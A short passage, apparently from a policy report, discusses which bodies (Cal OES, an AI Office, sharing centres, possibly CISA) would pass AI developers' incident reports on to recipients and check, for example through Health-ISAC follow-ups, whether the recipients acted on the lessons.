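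Most of this work would fall to Cal OES, the AI Office and the sharing centres, none of which currently has a duty to do it. The planned federal notification system could give CISA or another agency the task for the whole country, if its designers decide that developers' reports should be passed on. Whoever does the work would also need to check whether recipients acted on the lessons. Health-ISAC, for instance, could ask its members three months after the alert whether they had searched their folders, and tell Cal OES how many had not.
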